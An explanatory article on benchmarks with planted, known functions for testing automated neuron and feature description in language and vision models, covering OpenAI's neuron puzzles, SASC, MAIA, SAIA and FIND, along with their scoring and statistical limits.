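# Known-function benchmarks for testing automated neuron and feature description

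## What a neuron description claims, and how language models write one

Automated neuron description is a technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model receives evidence about one small part of a network and writes a short English description of what that part responds to or does, such as "legal terms and court case references". People used to inspect each part and write these descriptions by hand, but modern networks have far too many parts for that. The automatic descriptions can be wrong, and readers can't easily tell when they are. Known-function benchmarks test the system that writes the descriptions on parts whose function the experimenters already know, usually because they built the parts themselves. A second kind of test changes a part of a real network and checks whether the network then behaves as the description implies.

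### Neurons, features and the text that activates them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, many of which contain neurons. For each token, a neuron combines the numbers that reach it, using weights learned in training, and outputs one number, called its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires on that token. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

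Researchers usually begin studying a neuron by looking at its top-activating examples. They run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the passages where it was highest. For image models, they keep images instead. If the passages are full of "2001" and "2002", the first guess is that the neuron responds to years.

Often the passages share no theme, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so the concepts have to share neurons.

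If concepts share neurons, single neurons may be the wrong thing to describe. Taken together, the activations in one layer on one token form a list of numbers, or a vector, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, a particular weighted mix of many neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps:

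$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each $f_i$ is one feature, and $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of $x$, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined hold between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. A feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token, so it also has top-activating examples, and the same description methods work on both.

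### How GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole routine. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and then help grade the descriptions. Most later work derives from this method.

1. **Collect.** The team ran excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the number of excerpts at 60,000; Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, put it at 50,000.
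2. **Explain.** For each neuron, GPT-4 received five of the top-activating excerpts as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received the description, without the activations, along with excerpts that had played no part in writing it. Its job was to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
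4. **Score.** The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

In the notation of *NeuronScope* (2026), which deals with polysemantic neurons, the score of a description $E$ for a neuron $n$ on a set of texts $D$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}(E, D) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{a}_n(E; D),\ a_n(D)\big)$$

where $a_n$ stands for the real activations and $\hat{a}_n$ for the predicted ones. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step. A score of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative score means that they tend to move in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues ran much the same procedure on their SAE features, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and their first few results give a feel for the scale. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33.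 "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is what one would expect of a description that fits half of all English words.

The choice of scoring texts strongly affects the score. A typical neuron is silent on most tokens, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing to predict. The usual remedy is to score on ten 64-token excerpts (640 tokens in total), five where the neuron fires strongly and five picked at random. This mixture also makes the task easier, because strong firings stand out against a quiet background. When Cunningham and colleagues scored on random excerpts alone, scores were significantly lower, as they had been for Bills and colleagues.

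OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons received descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Its summary of the work explained that a score this high means that "according to GPT-4" the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of descriptions overall scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report a mean score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10, even on the easier mixture of excerpts. Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt on randomly chosen neurons, with a cheaper model as simulator, and got a mean of about 0.12. Scores were lower still in deeper layers and fell sharply for larger models.

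Low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. If a neuron fires on five unrelated things, no short description will predict its activations well, however good the describer. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions that would be easier to describe. They wrote a description of a random direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated. In layer 10 this brought the average score to 0.718. That figure is somewhat inflated because the search optimised the same score it reports. Still, it suggests that the procedure can do well when the thing it describes has a compact description.

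Zhang and Wang still call this method the standard pipeline, although many groups now replace the token-by-token prediction with simpler questions, such as whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses the original simulation as one of four scoring methods, with Google's Gemini Flash predicting activations from 0 to 10.

### Three claims in one description

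*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 describes as "years between 2000 and 2003". Even a short description like this can commit us to a lot about how the neuron behaves.

A description such as "years from 2000 to 2003" most plainly means that the neuron fires on the concept. The neuron should therefore fire on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003" when they appear in sentences given to the model. If it doesn't fire on "2001", the description is too broad. People also tend to take the description to mean that the neuron fires only on the concept. In that case, if it fires on "pizza" or "$5.75", the description is too narrow. Huang and colleagues combine these two claims into the condition that, for every input in a test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs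 to the set of strings that the description picks out.

The third claim, that the model uses the neuron to handle years, does not follow from the other two. A neuron could fire on exactly the right four years while having no effect on the later layers, which get the year from somewhere else. Researchers say information is *encoded* in a neuron if someone could read it off the neuron's activation, and *used* if changing the neuron changes the model's output accordingly.

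The test for use is a swap. GPT-2 XL can complete the prompt "The year after 2002 is" with "2003". Now run the prompt "The year after 2000 is", note the neuron's activation, and put that value in place of the neuron's own value while the model processes the 2002 prompt. Everything else stays as it was. If this neuron carries the year that the model reasons with, the output should change to "2001". If the model still answers "2003", the neuron may well encode years, but this answer does not depend on it. The name for the swap is an interchange intervention. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, with $z$ the neuron's value on $s$, the description predicts

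$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $a \leftarrow z$ means setting the neuron to $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the part of the output that matters, in this case the predicted year.

A unit can also be easy to describe by its effects but nearly impossible to describe by its inputs. EleutherAI, a research group that published open tools for describing SAE features in 2024, found a feature that fires on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. The activating text doesn't explain the feature, but the feature raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word, so "promotes gendered pronouns" describes it well. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature whose inputs and effect fit together. It fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made a following "s" less likely.

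The simulation score tests the first two of these claims, but it penalizes descriptions less for being too broad than for being too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word 'stop'", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation, because a sample built around strong firings contains few cases of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. Huang and colleagues later found that even the top-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons often mispredicted when the neuron would fire.

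The score does not test the third claim. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that a neuron that fires on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or might help track the number of sentences, and that a description of its inputs would be the same in either case. Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on outputs. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, measure how far the model's predicted next words shift, and compare that with the shift from replacing the real activations with their average. But this score takes a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on the correlation, which they judged a reasonable substitute.

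The wording of a description can also be ambiguous. One of GPT-4's descriptions in the OpenAI data reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or the ingredients of a pizza. Anyone testing such a description first has to decide what it means, and that decision can change whether the description passes.

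### Why nobody knows the true function of a real neuron

Researchers cannot mark a description directly against the neuron's true function, because no record of that function exists. Training adjusted the neuron's weights, along with a billion others, to make the whole model better at predicting text, and no step in that process labelled what the neuron does. Nor can researchers find the function by testing every input, because the possible inputs are endless. Zhang and Wang note that experimenters can directly check the relation between units and concepts when they set it up themselves, but that in an ordinary language model nobody has a full list of the concepts or of which unit goes with which.

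A human expert is of limited help, because the expert works from much the same top-activating examples and also ends up with a hypothesis. The right description may not be short, and there may be no word for the concept. The simulation score is also limited, because one language model writes the description and the same model or another grades it. If both miss a pattern, the description's correlation will be somewhat lower, but no one will learn what the pattern was. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a later report on finding features with SAEs, acknowledges a lack of good ways to check whether an interpretation is valid.

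One of the two ways researchers have found around this is to plant a known function. An experimenter writes a small program that returns a high number on the years 2000 to 2003 and a low number on everything else, presents it to the describer as though it were a neuron, and compares the describer's answer with the program. The correct description is then known, including edge cases such as whether 2003 counts. Bills and colleagues included a small set of these, which they called neuron puzzles. Planted functions are limited to what experimenters think of, and real neurons can be much messier, so a good result on planted functions may not carry over to real ones. A bad result is more informative, because if a describer cannot recover a clean rule that fits in one sentence, there is little reason to trust it on a neuron that may not have one.

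The other way tests a real neuron, whose correct description is unknown. The experimenter uses the description to predict how changing the neuron will affect the model's behaviour, then makes the change and checks, as in the swap of 2000 for 2002. This tests the claim about use, which is the one that matters to anyone who wants to edit a model or predict what it will do. It is harder to set up, because the task must depend on the concept in the description and the model must already perform it perfectly, or its own mistakes will confuse the result. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. Huang and colleagues count even one passed task as strong evidence for a description, but they think confidence should drop only a little with each failure, because some other task might have passed. When a description fails, the experimenter still has to find out what the neuron does.

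## Small sets of planted neurons: OpenAI's puzzles, SASC's text modules and MAIA's vision neurons

Planting functions by hand is slow, and the first groups to do it made few. Bills and colleagues wrote 19 puzzles, a team led from Microsoft Research built 54 text functions, and a group at MIT built artificial neurons for images. The three groups planted their functions and scored the answers in different ways, so a correct answer is stronger evidence in some of these sets than in others.

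### OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles

A neuron puzzle is a made-up neuron, consisting of a rule in English and a set of text excerpts with invented activations that follow the rule. The describer reads the excerpts and activations as it would for a real neuron. William Saunders of the OpenAI team had the idea, and his colleague Henk Tillman built the set.

The project page of Lee and colleagues lists three of the rules. In one, the neuron fires on a word that replaces the usual word in a common idiom. Another fires on words about stopping or preventing something, but only when the sentence negates them. The third fires only on years that are historically wrong.

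The wrong-years rule shows how top-activating examples can mislead. Suppose one excerpt dates the first moon landing to 1971 and another dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987. The activation is high on "1971" and "1987" and zero on the surrounding words. The description "years in historical passages" fits every example, so to find the actual rule, a describer has to check the dates against historical facts and recognize that they are all wrong.

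Adding more top-activating examples would not help, because every wrong year is also a year, so any example that supports the true rule supports the mistaken one equally well. Only a correct year with no activation could distinguish the two rules. Because the neuron doesn't fire on correct years, they appear in the top-activating excerpts only when they happen to be near a wrong one.

GPT-4 made this mistake. With the original OpenAI prompt, it described the puzzle as "numerical representations of specific years in historical events", and Lee and colleagues marked all three of its attempts wrong. It also failed all three attempts at the negated-stopping puzzle, answering "verbs related to cessation or stopping". That puzzle resembles a real "don't stop" neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering the neuron during the project and being the first to notice that the descriptions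 were too broad.

GPT-4's success depended on how the prompt presented the evidence. The original prompt lists the passage token by token, which makes it hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried a "Summary" prompt, which shows the passage as ordinary text followed by a list of the strongest tokens, and GPT-4 solved all three displayed puzzles on every attempt. With a "Highlight" prompt, which keeps the text readable and puts brackets around the strongest tokens, it failed on all three, so readability can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues chose which puzzles to display, and the contrast may be weaker in the other sixteen.

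Lee and colleagues scored the full set automatically. They used a sentence-embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, and scored each description by the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the true rule. Across 19 puzzles with three descriptions each, GPT-4 averaged 0.856 with the original prompt and 0.866 with Summary. The standard errors were around 0.005, so the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the two averages as independent. Lee and colleagues describe their puzzle results as "on the edge of statistical significance" and attribute this to the small number of puzzles.

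The similarity score of 0.866 is also hard to interpret. "Specific years in historical events" and "historically inaccurate years" share most of their meaning, so a wrong answer like the first probably gets a high score. Marking by hand gives a clearer result but needs judgement. For the idiom puzzle, Lee and colleagues accepted "literal translations of idiomatic expressions or phrases" and rejected "idiomatic expressions and their variations", but a stricter marker might have rejected both.

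The human baseline for the puzzles came from one person, Rajan Troll, whom Bills and colleagues thank in their acknowledgments. One solver can show that a puzzle gives enough evidence to find the rule, which matters because a describer should not be faulted for failing an impossible puzzle. Measuring how well people do would take more solvers. For real neurons, Bills and colleagues had contractors write descriptions for comparison and reported that GPT-4's were worse.

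### SASC and its 54 text modules

A researcher could settle the wrong-years puzzle by writing a new sentence with a correct year in it and checking whether the neuron fires, but that requires a planted function that can respond to any text. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 functions of this kind to test a method called SASC (Summarize and Score). They use "text module" for anything that takes in text and returns one number, such as a neuron's activation averaged over a passage or a statistical model that predicts how a small region of a person's brain responds to speech.

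SASC needs only the inputs and outputs of the module. GPT-3 does the reading and writing.

1. **Search.** SASC cuts a body of text into three-word phrases, runs each phrase through the module and keeps the 50 with the highest output.
2. **Summarise.** GPT-3 reads 30 of the 50, chosen at random so that a few odd phrases at the very top don't dominate, and proposes five candidate descriptions.
3. **Test.** For each candidate, GPT-3 writes 20 new sentences, ten that fit the description and ten that don't, and SASC runs them all through the module.
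4. **Choose.** SASC returns the candidate with the largest gap between the two groups.

The gap is the explanation score. With $f$ for the module and $\sigma_f$ for the standard deviation of its output on the original text, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\text{Text}^+$ stands for sentences that fit the description and $\text{Text}^-$ for the unrelated ones. A score of 1 means that fitting sentences raised the module's average output by one standard deviation.

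Unlike the simulation score, this test penalizes descriptions that are too broad. If SASC proposed "years" for the wrong-years neuron, GPT-3 would write sentences with mostly correct years, the neuron would rarely activate, and the score would be low. The test penalizes descriptions that are too narrow less. If a module responds to all sports and the description mentions only tennis, the tennis sentences still produce high outputs, and the score doesn't reflect that the description omits football.

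Singh and colleagues planted each function with a key phrase, such as "related to math", taken from a collection of datasets that each have a simple description. The module embeds the input text and the key phrase with the same embedding model, $e$, and returns the negative distance between them:

$$f(x) = -\lVert e(x) - e(k) \rVert$$

Text about mathematics is closer to the phrase $k$ than text about cooking, so it gets a higher value. The team read each answer and marked it correct if they judged it essentially equivalent to the key phrase. They ran the test three times in each of three settings and compared SASC with a version that skips the testing step.

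| Setting | SASC | Summary without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Restricted corpus | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Noisy module | 67.9% | 45.6% |

In the default setting, SASC searched the dataset that matched the module, such as text about mathematics for a mathematics module. In the restricted setting, it searched a dataset picked at random from the 54. In the noisy setting, Singh and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation three times the module's own, to the outputs that SASC used to rank phrases.

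Testing the candidates added about 13 points in the first two settings and 22 under noise. The larger gain makes sense because the noise affected only the search and summary steps. It scrambled the ranking of phrases, but the later test used the module's clean outputs and could still reject bad candidates. A neuron that was noisy at every step would probably be harder to describe.

People quote the default figure, but the restricted one is probably a better guide to real use, where nobody knows beforehand which texts are relevant. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the restricted setting is too easy, because the search text still comes from the collection that supplied the key phrases. The module's graded output may also help, since a phrase faintly related to mathematics still gets a slightly higher value than an unrelated one, so even unsuitable text can provide hints.

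Two older approaches did very badly on the same modules. Using a module's gradients to construct inputs that activate it strongly recovered 9% of the key phrases, and a standard topic model recovered 11%. Changing the helper model mattered much less. Accuracy was 87% when LLaMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, replaced GPT-3 for writing the summaries, and 85% when it replaced GPT-3 for writing the test sentences.

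Many of SASC's errors were near misses. For "derogatory" it returned "negative language and criticism". For "ungrammatical" it returned "language", which omits the idea of incorrect grammar, but Singh and colleagues note that some modules may represent their key phrase imperfectly. This module measures how close a text is to the *word* "ungrammatical", so a well-formed sentence about grammar might score higher than a garbled one about fishing. In that case, "language" would be a fair description of what the module does. When a planted function's behaviour differs from the label the experimenter intended, an accurate description can be marked wrong.

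The set is also easier than OpenAI's because the module's value depends only on closeness to a key phrase, with no second condition. A three-word phrase can hardly show that a year is wrong, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses patterns that depend on long context and describes only what drives a module's highest outputs.

The 54 modules do provide a check on the explanation score. Accuracy rose with the score in all three settings, so a high score is some evidence that a description is right when no answer key exists. Singh and colleagues relied on this when they described 1,500 learned directions, much like SAE features, in BERT, an older language model. Compared with 31 descriptions that people had written in earlier work, SASC's scored higher 61% of the time and averaged 1.6 against 1.0. Part of this advantage comes from selection, because SASC picks the best of five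 candidates by that same score and the human descriptions were not selected this way.

### MAIA and its synthetic vision neurons

SASC runs the same four steps on every module, whereas an interpretability agent chooses its own experiments and decides when it has enough evidence. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent for image models that runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. When a user asks about a neuron, GPT-4V writes a short Python program that runs an experiment. It then receives the resulting images and activations, and either writes another program or gives its description.

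The programs can call a handful of tools:

- one returns the 15 images from a standard photograph collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most;
- one generates new images from a text prompt;
- one edits an existing image according to an instruction, such as adding antelope horns to a horse;
- one passes images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the current hypothesis, and asks for a description or for what the images have in common;
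- one keeps a log of results for later experiments.

Image editing lets MAIA catch an explanation that is too broad, which is the likely mistake in the wrong-years puzzle. Suppose a neuron fires on dogs only when there is a leash in the picture. Most of the top 15 images will show a dog on a leash, and "dogs" is a natural first guess. MAIA can remove the leash from one of these photographs and measure the activation again. If the activation drops sharply, "dogs" was too broad.

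To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons from two existing image models. Grounded DINO finds the objects named in a text prompt, and SAM traces their outlines. The prompt specifies the planted function. The neuron's activation is the probability that the concept is present in a given image, and the neuron also returns a copy of the image masked to show where the concept is. Some neurons fire on a single concept, others on either of two, and the most complex fire on one concept only when another is also present.

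The concepts came from 60,000 descriptions that people had written of real neurons in seven vision models. Researchers had collected these for MILAN, an earlier system that describes a neuron in a single pass from its top-activating images, without running experiments. MILAN was the baseline, so the choice of concepts, if it favoured either system, probably favoured MILAN. MAIA was also compared with human experts, who wrote their own programs with the same tools.

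People then saw pairs of descriptions and picked the one closer to the planted concept. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, the judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to the human experts'.

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a second comparison on the synthetic neurons and on 100 real neurons from each of three vision models. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts from each of the descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and the experts, seven that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. The team generated the images and measured the neuron's activation on them. MAIA's descriptions predicted activation better than MILAN's on all three real models and were often level with those of the experts, who had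 described a random quarter of the neurons. Results on the synthetic neurons were similar.

Neither test measures how often MAIA finds the planted function, so there is no equivalent of SASC's 88% success rate. A judge who has to choose between two descriptions will choose one even if both are wrong. The activation test has the same limit, and Rott Shaham and colleagues say it mainly discriminates between methods. The results therefore support the claim that MAIA is better than MILAN and about as good as an expert with the same tools. The team also reports that MAIA still needs a person to steer it away from confirmation bias and conclusions based on a few images.

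MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026), published in October, uses it to label visual concepts that SAEs have found, with a shortened prompt and models small enough to run locally. The prompt instructs MAIA to conclude after 25 rounds of experiments.

### From planted neurons to planted biases

Members of the MIT group later planted functions in whole image-recognition systems. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 object detectors that each depend on something they shouldn't. For example, one recognises birds more confidently against a beach, and another responds more strongly to an apron when a woman is wearing it.

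Each system combines two models. An object detector looks for the bird, and if it finds none, the system returns a low random score. If it finds one, a second model checks for the beach, and the system returns the full score if the beach is there and a reduced score if it isn't. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependence. The 130 systems cover 18 types of dependence, including colour, material, background, and the age or sex of people in the picture. Some reverse a familiar association to catch an agent that guesses from stereotypes instead of using the evidence. For example, one apron detector scores higher when a man is wearing the apron.

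The group's new agent, SAIA, works like MAIA but has to test its conclusion. A separate language model writes prompts for two groups of images, one that should score high if the conclusion is right and one that should score low. SAIA generates the images and runs them through the system. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round, up to ten in total. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

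Li and colleagues scored each description on predictiveness, the share of 20 newly generated images for which it correctly predicts a high or low response. SAIA's average score rose over the rounds, approached the true description's score, and beat both a MILAN-style method and a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model. But SAIA uses a very similar check to decide whether to continue, so some of the gain comes from optimizing for nearly the same measure it is scored on. The team partly controlled for this by running ten MAIA-style agents and keeping the answer with the highest predictiveness, and SAIA beat that too.

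SAIA's advantage was smaller when descriptions were compared with the planted answer. GPT-4 read the true description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. At the stronger setting of $\alpha$, it picked SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA also did worse on the systems with reversed associations, which Li and colleagues attribute to the underlying language model's prior assumptions.

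Ten extra systems had two planted dependencies each. Five responded only when both were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach, and five responded to either. SAIA found both dependencies in four of the five "and" systems but in only one of the five "or" systems. The MAIA-style agent did not find both in any of the ten. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents stop once they have found one dependency that works. This looks like the error in the wrong-years puzzle, except that here the accepted answer is too narrow. In an "or" system, the description "wooden benches" passes any test made of wooden benches, and the agent has no particular reason to try a metal bench on a beach.

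### What a score on 19 items can settle

A confidence interval shows how much a score could owe to luck. The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a describer that solves a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ puzzles, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

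With $n = 19$ the intervals are wide.

| Puzzles solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 19 | 26% | 12% to 49% |
| 10 of 19 | 53% | 32% to 73% |
| 14 of 19 | 74% | 51% to 88% |
| 19 of 19 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

A describer that solves 10 puzzles may be no worse than one that solves 14, and even one that solves them all could have a true failure rate of one in six. Comparing two describers puzzle by puzzle is more sensitive because it controls for differences in puzzle difficulty, but it still detects only large gaps. If the two disagree on only a few puzzles, the difference passes the usual 5% threshold only when there are at least six disagreements and all of them favor the same describer.

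Running the same puzzles several times adds little information. The project page of Lee and colleagues shows three puzzles under five prompts, with three attempts each. In 14 of those 15 sets, the attempts were either all right or all wrong. So 57 answers to 19 puzzles contain little more information than 19 answers would. The same caution applies to SASC's three runs on its 54 modules. If we count only the modules, the interval is about 77% to 94% for the 88% result, and about 53% to 78% for the 67% result on the restricted corpus.

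SAIA was tested on five "and" systems and five "or" systems. It got four of the "and" systems right (confidence interval 38% to 96%) and one of the "or" systems (4% to 62%). The MAIA-style agent got none of either right. The difference on the "and" systems is barely significant at the 5% level, and the difference on the "or" systems is no evidence that SAIA is better at them.

These intervals are also valid only if the puzzles are a random sample of the functions we care about, which they aren't. A thousand more puzzles by the same authors would narrow the intervals but would not make the sample random.

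Small sets can still expose a specific fault. In all three attempts with the original prompt, GPT-4 described a neuron for negated stopping as a neuron for stopping. The Summary prompt produced better answers, which shows that the evidence contained the negation and that the original prompt can miss such a condition. Small sets can also distinguish methods whose scores are very far apart, such as SASC at 88% and the gradient method at 9%.

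Small sets of planted neurons are much less useful for measuring how often a fault occurs or which kinds of function cause it. Estimating a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 functions, and comparing single concepts with "or" rules and exceptions takes about 250 of each kind. FIND, an earlier benchmark whose procedure the MIT group followed for MAIA's synthetic neurons, has about two thousand functions.

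## FIND: two thousand functions with known answers

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) has 2,275 planted functions, about forty times as many as SASC's 54 text modules. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*, generated most of them with a program. They started from a library of simple functions, combined some and deliberately damaged others, and sampled the benchmark from the resulting functions.

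FIND has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 functions on strings of letters, and 275 functions that a language model simulates. The last group is the closest to real neurons. Each function is a Python script that the describer can run on any input but cannot read. An interpretability agent can send many inputs in one command.

Every answer includes an English description. For functions on numbers and strings, the describer also writes Python code that should behave like the hidden function. For functions that might contain an exception, it has to give the exception's location.

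### Functions on numbers and strings

Each numeric function starts as a standard formula, such as a straight line, sine wave, square root or absolute value. Schwettmann and colleagues draw its parameters at random, including a scale and an offset between −30 and 30. They then complicate many of the formulas in one of four ways, each used for about 15% of the numeric set.

Composition adds or multiplies two simple functions, as in $(ax+b)+|x|$, to imitate a network component that does two things at once. Noise adds a random number drawn from one of three distributions to each output, so the describer has to find the underlying formula.

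Corruption replaces the function's values on part of the number line with values very close to its overall average. The corrupted part may be a strip between 5 and 20 units wide, everything outside such a strip, or everything beyond some point. Schwettmann and colleagues compare this to a real network that behaves oddly on some inputs because of bias in its training data.

Approximation replaces the formula with a small neural network trained to imitate it on 10,000 points between −100 and 100. However, describers may test values from −128 to 128, and the scoring covers that whole range. Networks of this type tend to continue in a straight line outside their training range, so one trained on a sine wave would stop resembling it there. A describer who answered "a sine wave" would then be right about the formula but wrong about roughly a fifth of the scored range.

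The string functions are simple operations such as reversing a word, capitalising it, or replacing one letter with another. One of them, taken from an old set of analogy puzzles, replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "abc" becomes "abd". Compositions apply two operations in order and make up 70% of the string set. For example, changing the last letter of "apple" this way gives "applf", and reversing that gives "flppa". A person shown only "apple" and "flppa" can easily notice the reversal but miss the changed letter.

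### Neurons and facts acted out by Vicuna

The other 275 functions run on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. Of these, 140 imitate a neuron that responds to one concept, such as winter sports, chess or Buddhism. The paper calls these concepts entities. When the describer submits a word, the script asks Vicuna to return 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The script then outputs a number that measures how strongly Vicuna leans towards 1:

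$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}, \qquad p_i = e^{\mathrm{logit}_i}$$

$\mathrm{logit}_i$ is the raw score that Vicuna assigns to $i$ as the next token. The output $s$ is between 0 and 1, like a neuron's activation on a fixed scale. For example, the word "train" gives 0.129 for the neuron planted with "road transport", so Vicuna assigned 0 nearly seven times the probability of 1.

Sixty more functions respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The remaining 75 map an input to a fact about it, such as a country to its capital or a gemstone to its colour. Each of the 25 relations has a plain version and two versions with an exception. One version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for every country in Asia, and another does so for South America.

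Schwettmann and colleagues checked whether Vicuna carried out its assigned functions faithfully. People supplied ten related words for each of the 140 concepts, and the team ran them through the planted neurons along with ten unrelated words. The average output was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones. On the relations, Vicuna returned the correct fact 91.2% of the time.

Some neurons do worse than these averages suggest. The "politics" neuron averaged only 0.508 on its related words, the "lighthouses" neuron 0.493 and the "hiking" neuron 0.384. Others respond too strongly to unrelated words. The "linguistics" neuron averaged 0.464 on them, and the neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.708, against 0.893 on related words.

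A describer might study the hiking neuron carefully, find that it responds weakly to many hiking words, and report something narrower than "hiking". That could accurately describe the function's behavior, but the answer key would still be "hiking". SASC's "ungrammatical" module had the same problem. Vicuna may also add associations that nobody planted. Schwettmann and colleagues give the example of a mathematics neuron that responds more to men than to women, and acknowledge that their scoring gives no credit for discovering this bias.

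### Marking code and marking descriptions

For numeric functions, the score compares the describer's code $g$ with the planted function $f$ between −128 and 128, using a normalised squared error:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}$$

The error is the average squared difference between the code's output and the function's, divided by the function's average squared value. Code that always returns zero gets an error of exactly 1. An answer counts as a success if its error is below 0.1.

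This threshold can be easy to meet because the denominator includes the function's offset. Take a sine wave of height 3 that oscillates around 20. Code that returns 20 for every input misses the wave entirely but still passes, with an error of $4.5/404.5$, or about 0.01. The same happens whenever the offset is more than about 2.1 times the height of the wave in magnitude, which is nearly a quarter of cases if both are drawn evenly from −30 to 30.

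A describer can also miss a corrupted strip and still pass. The average of $|x|$ over the range is 64. Suppose the function returns about 64 between −10 and 10, and the describer's code returns $|x|$ everywhere. This strip is the widest in the benchmark and is where missing it raises the error most, but the error is only about 0.05.

The standard for string code is much stricter. The describer's code has to match the planted function's output exactly on ten test strings.

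English descriptions can't be run as code, so Schwettmann and colleagues test them with a three-way choice. A separate language model, the evaluator, is given the description and three examples of behaviour. One example comes from the planted function, such as Germany giving Berlin, and the other two come from other functions of the same type, such as Germany giving Europe and ruby giving red. The evaluator picks the example that fits the description, and repeats this for ten sets of three. For the concept neurons, the examples are single words. A useless description would score about 0.33, the rate expected from random guessing.

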